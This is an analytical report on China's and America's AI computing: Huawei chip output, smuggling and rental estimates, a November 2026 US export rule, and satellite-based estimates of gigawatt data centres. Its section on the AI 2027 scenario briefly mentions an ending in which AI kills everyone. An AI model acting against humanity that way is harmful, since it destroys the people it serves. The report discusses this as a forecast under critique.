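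Nvidia's lead per chip is growing. Its B300 can do 13.5 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, the least precise format in common use, against 2 for Huawei's Ascend 950. Epoch expects this roughly sevenfold lead to reach 17.5-fold in 2027. It expects no Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024, until late 2028. Huawei sped up its plans in September 2026. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Epoch's summary of the study, Somala and Bye (2026) use a sevenfold improvement over Huawei's next two generations instead of the fourfold assumed in the full study. They still expect Huawei to be about four years behind in 2030. Part of the new gain comes from better handling of low-precision numbers, so the chips may improve less on the 8-bit measure used to calculate H100-equivalents.

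Huawei has two ways to reduce the disadvantage. The first is to connect many more chips into one system. It plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard system has 72. Unlike Nvidia's chips, however, Huawei's cannot all communicate at full speed at the same time, so the benefit depends on keeping most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. The second, longer-term way is to stack logic dies, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. China can still import most of the equipment for bonding dies because US controls do not cover it. But Huawei plans no stacked AI chip before 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship one in 2028.

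More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would not close the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's. Epoch calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with China's HBM production expanding 18-fold, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

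### Four sources of computing

Huawei's output is only part of what Chinese developers can use. ChinaTalk added up every source it could find in 2026, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
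| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk's total for China is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Chinese companies' share of ownership, just over 5%, is much lower because it excludes smuggled and rented chips, which make up more than half of ChinaTalk's total.

Legal imports are the easiest to estimate because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue. Huawei accounts for almost four-fifths of the capacity of Chinese-made chips, and Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu account for most of the rest.

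Smuggling estimates are much less certain. For 2024, ChinaTalk used an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which thought the number could be anywhere from 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation 200,000 times, drawing each unknown quantity at random from a plausible range, and got a median of 312,000. The median had been 240,000 before news broke of a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, and another such case could easily raise it by a further 30%.

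Rental is the largest source and the hardest to measure. Its biggest component is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses through the American cloud company Oracle. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk added an allowance for undiscovered rentals, and none of the four large American cloud companies would say how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms. ChinaTalk cites network delays as a reason to doubt that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, but these delays hardly matter for training. A commenter on the article suggested a likelier obstacle, China's restrictions on sending its users' data abroad.

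ChinaTalk got its range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, by adding up the low ends of the four estimates and, separately, the high ends. The true total would be near either limit only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction, so the real 90% range is narrower unless the errors are related.

Two other figures support the central estimate. A separate estimate by a colleague at ChinaTalk, based on how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, also came to about 2.8 million. According to an official Chinese speech, the country had 1,590 exaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025. If these are 16-bit operations, as is usual in China, they equal about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply for chips inside China. It is unclear whether the official figure includes smuggled chips, and Chinese computing statistics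 have sometimes been inconsistent.

The total leaves out the H200s that Nvidia sold in 2026, and it does not subtract chips that have worn out.

### The November 2026 crackdown

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was barred from importing. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

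A rule that took effect on 19 November largely closed this route. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. That is enough for a small company's experiments, but less than 1% of the computing capacity used to train Grok 4.

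Splitting the work among several sites will not do much to help suppliers stay under the limit, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network. To replace the million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent, suppliers would need more than 1,300 separate sites just under the limit. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts using them to serve Chinese customers above the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The firm thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals could be challenged.

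To curb smuggling, the same rule now requires sellers to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will send them on to China. Most sales to American companies in those countries are exempt. BIS also gave chip manufacturers fewer ways to show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip. This check might have exposed the orders Huawei placed through Sophgo.

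The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has faced scrutiny over his ties to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the government's account of the case. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

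The Information links Alice Huang to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. At $30,000 a chip, $7 billion would buy over 230,000 chips, about half of ChinaTalk's central estimate of the number smuggled so far. Some of the chips may have stayed outside China and served Chinese customers remotely, which was legal. The Information also reported on the Commerce Department's remote access rule (*Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*).

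The case also exposed a split within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for an agency announcing its own regulation. Bills in Congress would go further by having the Commerce Department track individual chips and letting Congress review licences for China. It is unclear how strictly BIS will enforce the rule or how many licences it will grant.

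### Do the controls work?

The best evidence that the controls limit China's supply is that Chinese companies tried to buy 3.4 million chips once the US government let them apply. Most were probably H200s or similar, each with about as much computing power as one H100. If so, Chinese companies asked for more computing power in six months than ChinaTalk estimates they have from all sources combined. Buyers often ask for more than they expect to get, but even half that number would show that Huawei and the smugglers were not meeting demand.

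Critics reply that the controls help Huawei by giving it customers who would rather buy from Nvidia. Nvidia's software is better partly because leading AI companies have spent years pushing its chips to their limits and reporting what breaks. Chinese developers who can only get Huawei's Ascend chips could help improve Huawei's software in the same way. Epoch AI takes this argument seriously, and adds that Chinese developers may be more willing than American companies to share details of their models with a chip designer. So far the effect looks weak. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips.

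In 2026 Huawei is short of parts, particularly memory, rather than customers. Turning more buyers away from Nvidia can't raise Huawei's output much during this shortage, and selling China more H200s would not lose Huawei many sales, since other buyers would take its chips. Critics of the controls have a stronger case for the years after 2028, when Huawei should have more memory and several years of customer complaints to learn from. The controls therefore reduce China's computing power now but risk strengthening Huawei later. If Epoch is right that Huawei will still be about four years behind in 2030, that trade-off favours Washington, at least until then.

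China has found no substitute for advanced lithography machines, and its stock of foreign memory is nearly gone. Finished chips have been much harder to control, because buyers can smuggle them or use them without bringing them to China. This makes the November rule important. If BIS enforces it and grants few licences, Chinese developers could lose access to about a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei will make in 2026, and would have far more reason to make Huawei's chips work.

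## 2024–2025: the argument for secret national projects and the forecast of a single Chinese zone

China's zones and hubs spread computing across the country, and US export controls limited the chips inside them. From mid-2024, some American analysts predicted that governments would instead take charge of their leading AI developers, gather the best researchers at guarded sites and hide the work from rivals.

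The best-known version of this argument is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He was a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. He had by then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

### Aschenbrenner's argument

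The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. By 2028 or 2029, AI will be doing much of the work of AI research, and by 2030 it will have produced superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.
2. A lead of a year or two in superintelligence, perhaps even a few months, will give a country a decisive military advantage.
3. China can compete if its leaders decide to, by building larger computing clusters and stealing American secrets.
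4. Private companies cannot protect those secrets from a determined Chinese effort.
5. The US government will therefore take charge of the work, probably by 2027 or 2028.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner supports the military claim with an analogy to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, he recalls, but the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 soldiers to Iraq's 20,000 to 50,000. He credits a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. If superintelligence could do decades of weapons research in a few years, a short lead in AI would produce a long lead in weapons. But an army also has to test and build what its researchers design. Aschenbrenner mentions "many frictions" but thinks the advantage would still be decisive. If factories would take years to catch up with the designs, there is much less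 reason to expect a government takeover.

Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. China could also make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, which he thought good enough, although he called the quantity a "critical open question". China has since struggled to make enough. Huawei's output in 2026 is equivalent to about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and is limited by memory rather than electricity. In Aschenbrenner's argument, that leaves theft as China's main way to compete. He estimated that stolen algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a cluster at least ten times larger.

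He argues in *Lock Down the Labs* that American companies were doing very little to prevent this. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, though he thought only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. A security expert told him that even if companies launched a crash security programme, China could probably still steal the model weights by making that its top priority. His remedies include data centres with no outside connections, researchers working in secure government facilities, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He argues that only a government can impose the necessary vetting or threaten leakers with prison. He accepts that these measures would slow research, but would rather work at 90% of the speed than have the results stolen.

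His evidence that China had already infiltrated the laboratories is thinner. He describes one arrest, of a Chinese national for stealing AI code from Google, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed the laboratories were fully penetrated. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year-long investigation, states more confidently that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories.

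A need for state protection wouldn't by itself justify merging the companies, but Aschenbrenner has other reasons. He thinks it reckless to let a chief executive command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and doubts that competing companies would slow down when safety required it. In *IV. The Project*, he imagines defence contracts or a joint venture rather than literal nationalisation. Laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", yet he also calls the project the only sane option and wants it to start early.

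Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast of AGI by 2027 relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. This is an objection to the date, and Aschenbrenner could make the same case for a government project if AGI arrived in 2035.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress soon received a similar proposal from its own advisers. On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress had created in 2000, published 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. The first was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes the Commission as well respected in Washington.

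The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended two actions for the programme, both much less dramatic than its name. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in US defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. In effect, the programme would have paid private companies to go faster, and the recommendation did not mention a secret site, a merger of laboratories or restrictions on researchers.

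It also lacked a clear end point. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains that would also surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first half of this definition but not the second.

The Commission had little evidence that China was in such a race. It found that China had mixed success in AI and the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and models. Its 793-page annual report mentioned AGI only where it recommended the programme. The Commission did mention Project 596, the national effort that produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964. China has therefore run a project of this kind before, though under Mao and with a planned economy.

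The US government had not taken over AI development by September 2025, when *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) described it as mainly private, with minimal oversight. The paper proposed safety features for a government-run project in case one was created.

### The scenario's Chinese zone

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. It includes a detailed account of how China might centralise its AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, like Aschenbrenner, had worked at OpenAI. The group presents the story as its best guess and considers the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because that part mostly extends existing trends. This confidence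 shouldn't carry over to the prediction that China's leader will nationalise AI research, because such a decision doesn't extend an existing trend.

In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing in mid-2026. Its own chips are about three years behind the best American designs, and DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. The General Secretary, who has been suspicious of software companies, now commits fully to AI and orders Chinese developers to share information. Over the next year, their best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent.

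The government also creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant on the coast of Jiangsu province, which AI 2027 describes as the world's largest nuclear plant. The zone has a huge data centre for DeepCent, plus "highly secure living and office spaces" where the researchers will eventually move. The collective already uses almost half of China's AI computing, and over 80% of new chips go to the zone, a share that rises above 90% by the end of the year. The rest of the country's AI computing is used for jobs such as recommending videos, is spread across many small clusters, or belongs to companies that don't want to give everything to the national effort.

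In the scenario, China pools its AI computing because a single national developer would be nearly level with OpenBrain, which has 14% of the world's total in 2026, while several companies sharing China's computing would each be far behind. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on chips, expects China to keep a roughly constant 12 to 13% of the world's AI computing through 2027 but to raise the proportion it devotes to AGI to 90%. This increases China's AGI effort from 2 or 3% of world computing to 12%. (Dean gives the starting proportion as 20% in one passage and 40% in another, and only 20% fits the result.)

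Aschenbrenner expects the United States to centralise AI development to protect its lead. In the scenario, China centralises because chips are scarce, and pooling them at a guarded site also makes them harder to sabotage.

### Checking the scenario's numbers

The zone grows quickly in the story. The national totals for 2027 below follow from the zone's size and its share of China's computing.

| Date in the scenario | China's total, in H100-equivalents | In the zone | Zone's power |
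|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 3 million | Chips just starting to arrive | Enough for the world's largest single cluster |
| February 2027 | About 5 million | 2 million (40%) | 2 gigawatts |
| August 2027 | About 8 million | 5 million (60%) | 4 gigawatts |

Most of these numbers fit together, but a few do not. China adds about 2 million H100-equivalents between mid-2026 and February 2027. If 80 to 90% of them go to the zone, it holds 1.6 to 1.8 million, or about a third of China's total rather than 40%. The 40% figure seems to include chips bought since early 2026, before the zone existed. In its August 2027 entry, AI 2027 says "almost all" Chinese computing works for DeepCent, but its own note puts 60% in the zone and another 15% at other sites, a total of 75%.

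The summary on the AI 2027 website makes stronger claims than the full text. In the summary, all new Chinese chips go to the zone, which contains 10% of the world's AI computing. In the full text, China as a whole has 10% in August 2027, and the zone has about 6%. The full text's lower figures are fairer to test.

The power figures look too low if the zone depends on Chinese chips. Running five million H100-equivalents on 4 gigawatts would mean 1,250 per megawatt, while Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 480. At Horinger's efficiency, the zone would need over 10 gigawatts. In the scenario, China smuggles in some of Nvidia's most efficient chips, which partly avoids this problem.

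The 12% estimate is better supported. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), published the same month, attributed 15% of AI supercomputer performance to China and about 75% to the United States. Its dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total and counted machines by location rather than user, so the difference between 12% and 15% means little.

### The theft of Agent-2

Chinese spies in the story have been taking OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years. The weights are harder to steal, because they form a file of several terabytes on a guarded server. China's leaders think they may get only one chance, so they wait for a better model. In February 2027 the spies steal Agent-2, which is tripling the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. With an insider's help, they copy the weights in less than two hours. A monitoring system detects the theft too late to stop it.

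The US president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little serious damage because the zone has closed its external connections and separated its internal systems. Yet in August DeepCent is still progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. This differs from the outcome Aschenbrenner feared, in which a stolen AI researcher would wipe out the American lead.

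The theft also leads the US government to tighten its control over OpenBrain. It adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, requires security clearances and later taps employees' phones. OpenBrain stays private because the president's advisers warn that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". By August, though, officials have a plan to seize other companies' data centres for OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world computing from 20% to 50%. They also ask the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres, and a single zone would be an obvious target.

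### What the predictions would look like if true

The scenario is specific enough to be wrong in ways that outsiders can check.

| Prediction | When | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Most new chips go to one site | From mid-2026 | Gigawatts of construction beside the Tianwan plant, and companies such as Alibaba and Tencent getting few new chips |
| One collective controls almost half of China's AI computing | Mid-2026 | Rival developers sharing unpublished methods and, by the end of 2026, model weights and parts of the same training work |
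| The best researchers join the collective and eventually live in the zone | Merger by about mid-2027 | Senior staff from several companies leaving their home cities for one guarded compound |
| China has about 12% of world AI computing | Mid-2026 | About 3 million H100-equivalents from all sources |
| China steals a leading American model | February 2027 | An American developer detecting the theft, then a sudden improvement in a Chinese model |

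The first prediction is the easiest to test. By February 2027 the zone would have about 25 times as much computing as Horinger has now, and a government could hide the purpose of such a site more easily than the site itself. No such site was known in December 2026. Companies could share methods without leaving any visible trace, so we can infer much less about the collective from a lack of public evidence. It is also too early to judge the predictions about the researchers' move and the theft.

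A new state-owned data centre would not confirm the forecast if most chips still went elsewhere, nor would travel limits on researchers who still worked for competing companies.

### Objections and replies

Perhaps the most serious objection is that Beijing may prefer several competing developers. DeepSeek came from outside the government's favoured institutes, and a planner who had merged all developers into one laboratory in 2022 might have missed it. A debate published by ChinaTalk in April 2025 favoured the view that China had no coordinated project to build AGI. Private companies did most of the work, and officials were more interested in practical uses.

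The scenario partly accounts for this, because it also has China leaving AI to companies until mid-2026. Beijing's actions in 2025 therefore can't refute it. Pooling would also have benefits, since rivals often repeat one another's failed experiments. The main question is whether falling behind would persuade Chinese leaders to give up competition in return for these benefits. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will streamline its AI bureaucracy and conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses. That would make policy more centralised and harder to read, but merging companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance would be much more difficult than merging ministries.

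Other critics thought the authors underrated Chinese chips. Dean's section on chip production focuses on TSMC and foreign memory makers such as SK Hynix, with little about Chinese factories. That same April, Huawei announced CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips into one system. Critics argued that it could rival Nvidia's systems for running large models. One of the authors replied that the forecast included Chinese-made, smuggled and legally imported chips. Huawei's system was about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could buy, and those companies were investing four to five times as much as Chinese companies. But the author gave China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030.

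The critics have a point about individual chips, since the scenario counts 2 million 910Cs as 800,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4 each, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 0.77. But the scenario also forecasts more Huawei chips in 2026 than Epoch does, and the two errors roughly cancel out. ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China's computing in 2026, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, is close to the scenario's 3 million.

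The last objection is that such forecasts could help cause what they predict. If American officials plan for a secret Chinese project, Chinese officials may see the plans and start one. Critics of the Commission recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians used an imaginary Soviet lead to justify an arms build-up. Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that they are "emphatically" not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the events don't happen. Their text supports this, since AI kills everyone in the ending where the race continues, while in the other the United States slows down and survives. But the forecast can still encourage a race if readers believe it and ignore the warning. This criticism applies more strongly to Aschenbrenner, because he recommends the project he predicts.

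### How Chinese media received the scenario

Chinese readers noticed the hostile framing. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined nine items, mostly from the first few days after publication. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, a discussion of the scenario drew about 155,000 views and many complaints of anti-China bias. Some users called the scenario semi-science fiction or suspected it was meant to influence US policy.

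Other outlets cut most or all of China's part in the scenario. An article on Sina Finance and The Paper, two mainstream sites, gave a timeline with every Chinese element missing. A Tencent News writer kept one line, about China waking up to AI in mid-2026, and joked that the country had already woken ahead of schedule. Smaller blogs included more of the Chinese material. One described the theft and China's consolidation of its research, and another retold the story faithfully and labelled it science fiction.

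Outsiders do not know whether writers, editors or officials made the cuts. The scenario's website remained accessible in China, although the story includes a coup against the Party. The study suggests that this could mean Beijing did not yet treat AGI as a security priority, and that tighter censorship of such forecasts would signal a change. It also offers a more mundane explanation, which seems likelier. Hardly anyone was reading about the scenario apart from the Zhihu thread, and Chinese censors worry most about material that might mobilise large numbers of people.

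## 2024–2026: American companies build gigawatt data centres

In the AI 2027 scenario, China gathers 2 million H100-equivalents at one guarded site by February 2027. The largest known AI data centre in late November 2026 had nearly 1.5 million, but it was in Memphis, Tennessee, and belonged to SpaceX. The next two, in Texas and Indiana, were also privately owned.

### From Colossus 1 to the gigawatt sites

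In April 2024 xAI, now part of SpaceX, began turning a former Electrolux factory in Memphis into a data centre called Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the site's first 100,000 H100-equivalents to the start of September, little more than four months later. Reusing the building saved time. By July 2025 the site had 276,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity and cooling were by then causing more trouble than chips. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes power equipment lagging behind the computing. In September 2025 xAI removed some of its chillers and began adding larger cooling towers, and Epoch AI estimates that about a quarter of the site's capacity was out of use until November. Quartz reported that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, gaining more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

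Three later sites are much bigger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* follows xAI's second Memphis site from the first land clearing in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* covers a campus in Indiana that Amazon has filled with chips of its own design, called Trainium2. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* covers eight buildings in Texas that the developer Crusoe put up for Oracle and OpenAI. These were the latest figures at the start of December 2026:

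| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX | Anthropic | 340 MW | 276,000 | $12.9 billion | Grid and gas turbines |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | About $47 billion | Gas turbines and batteries, with a new grid link |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39.3 billion | Apparently the grid |
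| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion | On-site gas plant and grid |

New Carlisle's entry for power is an inference. Epoch AI records backup generators and a substation there, but no power plant.

Epoch AI estimates each site's cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. The figure for Colossus 2 applies the same rate to its latest capacity. This method doesn't account for what each company paid, so it can't show whether Amazon saved money by designing its own chips.

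New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity. Its Trainium2 chips need about 1.3 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 for the Nvidia chips at Abilene.

### How fast the record grows

The title of largest AI data centre has changed hands repeatedly. New Carlisle, with 300,000 H100-equivalents, overtook Colossus 1 in June 2025. A Microsoft site near Atlanta was the largest that autumn, New Carlisle regained the lead in December, and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio passed it in February 2026. Epoch AI fitted a trend to ten such records since August 2024 and found that the largest site's computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months.

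The growth rate is based on only ten records, each of them an estimate. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates at random within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Later figures agree with that June 2026 analysis. Capacity rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 1.475 million at Colossus 2 in late November 2026, which is 3.9 doublings in just under 27 months, or one every 6.9 months.

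Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, the current largest, until the second half of 2027. If the trend continued, the largest site would have more than 5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, but Meta's Hyperion, the largest projected for that date, is expected to have 3.7 million.

Several of these companies were aiming for a gigawatt in 2026. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five sites would reach one gigawatt of total facility power, the measure that includes cooling. It expected the sites it tracked to need between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. Three of the five have got there:

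| Site | Construction began | Forecast for 1 GW | Estimated date reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 15 months |
| Abilene | May 2024 | July 2026 | November 2026 | 29 months |

The dates when sites reached a gigawatt come from converting each site's IT power at the usual ratios (1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for SpaceX) and, for Abilene, from an estimate of 147 megawatts per building. By the same arithmetic, Microsoft's Atlanta site and Meta's Prometheus, due in March and May 2026, were still short of a gigawatt in late November. All five sites were late, so it seems safe to add a few months to any announced date, although a two-month delay at a single site could easily be a dating error.

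The forecast of size was more accurate than the forecasts of timing. Epoch AI correctly forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

### Measuring a data centre from orbit

Companies publish some of these numbers, but outsiders can estimate the rest because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Equipment outside the building has to get rid of it, and a satellite can photograph that equipment. Epoch AI works in four steps:

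1. Count the cooling units. At Abilene, rows of rectangular chillers stand beside the buildings, each with 24 fans on top.
2. Infer how much heat they remove. Specifications for hundreds of cooling products show how a unit's capacity rises with the number and size of its fans and the floor space it takes up.
3. Derive IT power. The cooling equipment also removes heat from lights and power supplies, so the total has to be divided by an overhead to leave the computing equipment's share.
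4. Convert to chips. Dividing IT power by the power that one chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips, and their rated speed gives the H100-equivalents.

In September 2025, satellite images showed 121 chillers at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI thought could support 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts each. Its estimate for cooling towers, which evaporate water, could be checked directly at a Google site in Omaha. Epoch AI estimated that seven towers there, with two fans each, could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The water flow listed in a permit works out at about 212 megawatts.

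Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power per building at Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its models of cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Crusoe had separately reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building, or 824 megawatts across eight buildings.

The chips provide a check on that figure. Crusoe also disclosed that each building has 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200. A cabinet of 72 draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for the rest of the computing equipment, for a total of about 2.06 kilowatts per chip, so 50,000 chips need 103 megawatts. Together, the eight buildings have 400,000 chips and need 824 megawatts. Each chip has the computing power of about 2.55 H100s, so the site has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and needs 0.8 kilowatts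 for each one.

A developer using all of Abilene for one training run could repeat the main training of Grok 4 in about one to three weeks, allowing for the time that chips spend waiting for data. At the site's rated peak, it would take three days.

### How wrong the estimates might be

Epoch AI thinks its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value about 80% of the time. For a site it puts at 1,000 megawatts, that is a range of about 700 to 1,400, so the estimates alone are not precise enough to reliably rank New Carlisle above Abilene. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch expected New Carlisle to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, ranked it only fourth.

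Much of the error comes from cooling. A chiller can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how hard its operator runs it. In practice, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the figures suggested by other evidence about the same sites. Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of that evidence, so this was not a fully independent test of its accuracy.

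Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another causes larger errors. Analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated its capacity at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI had to estimate New Carlisle's capacity from permits, the efficiency of Amazon's chips, and a statement by the head of its cloud business that about 500,000 of them were running in Indiana.

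Epoch AI also has to estimate when the chips start working. It normally allows 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the building, and longer if the cooling or power equipment is late. Abilene's total depends partly on a similar estimate. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were working by 1 November, because in March they seemed to be about seven months behind an earlier building. If they were late, Abilene had about 764,000 H100-equivalents rather than a million.

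Satellite images can't show who is using the chips, or for what. Epoch AI often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, and the contracts between developers and chip owners are usually secret. The 99 sites Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, but it estimates that they account for only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. Most of the rest is probably at smaller sites, since a gigawatt campus is hard to overlook.

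### Electricity

Before a utility can agree to supply a gigawatt, it usually has to study the effect on its network and build new lines or substations. Developers have found it quicker to generate their own electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) examines the seven American sites of Stargate, a $500 billion project by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. At least three of them use or plan to use on-site gas plants, which costs more but avoids waiting for the grid.

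SpaceX took this furthest, installing gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests it may have done so because approval would be faster there. By June 2026 the turbines could support around 900 megawatts of IT power. The site also has batteries, which can absorb sudden swings in demand when thousands of chips start or stop together. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image from July 2026 showed 720 Tesla Megapacks, each about the size of a shipping container.

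Musk later announced, on 29 November 2026, that a 500-kilovolt connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, would add almost a gigawatt of grid power. The TVA had given no amount or date, and the last approval on record was for more than 100 megawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* confirms the connection and adds that the TVA does not expect it to affect local electricity rates.

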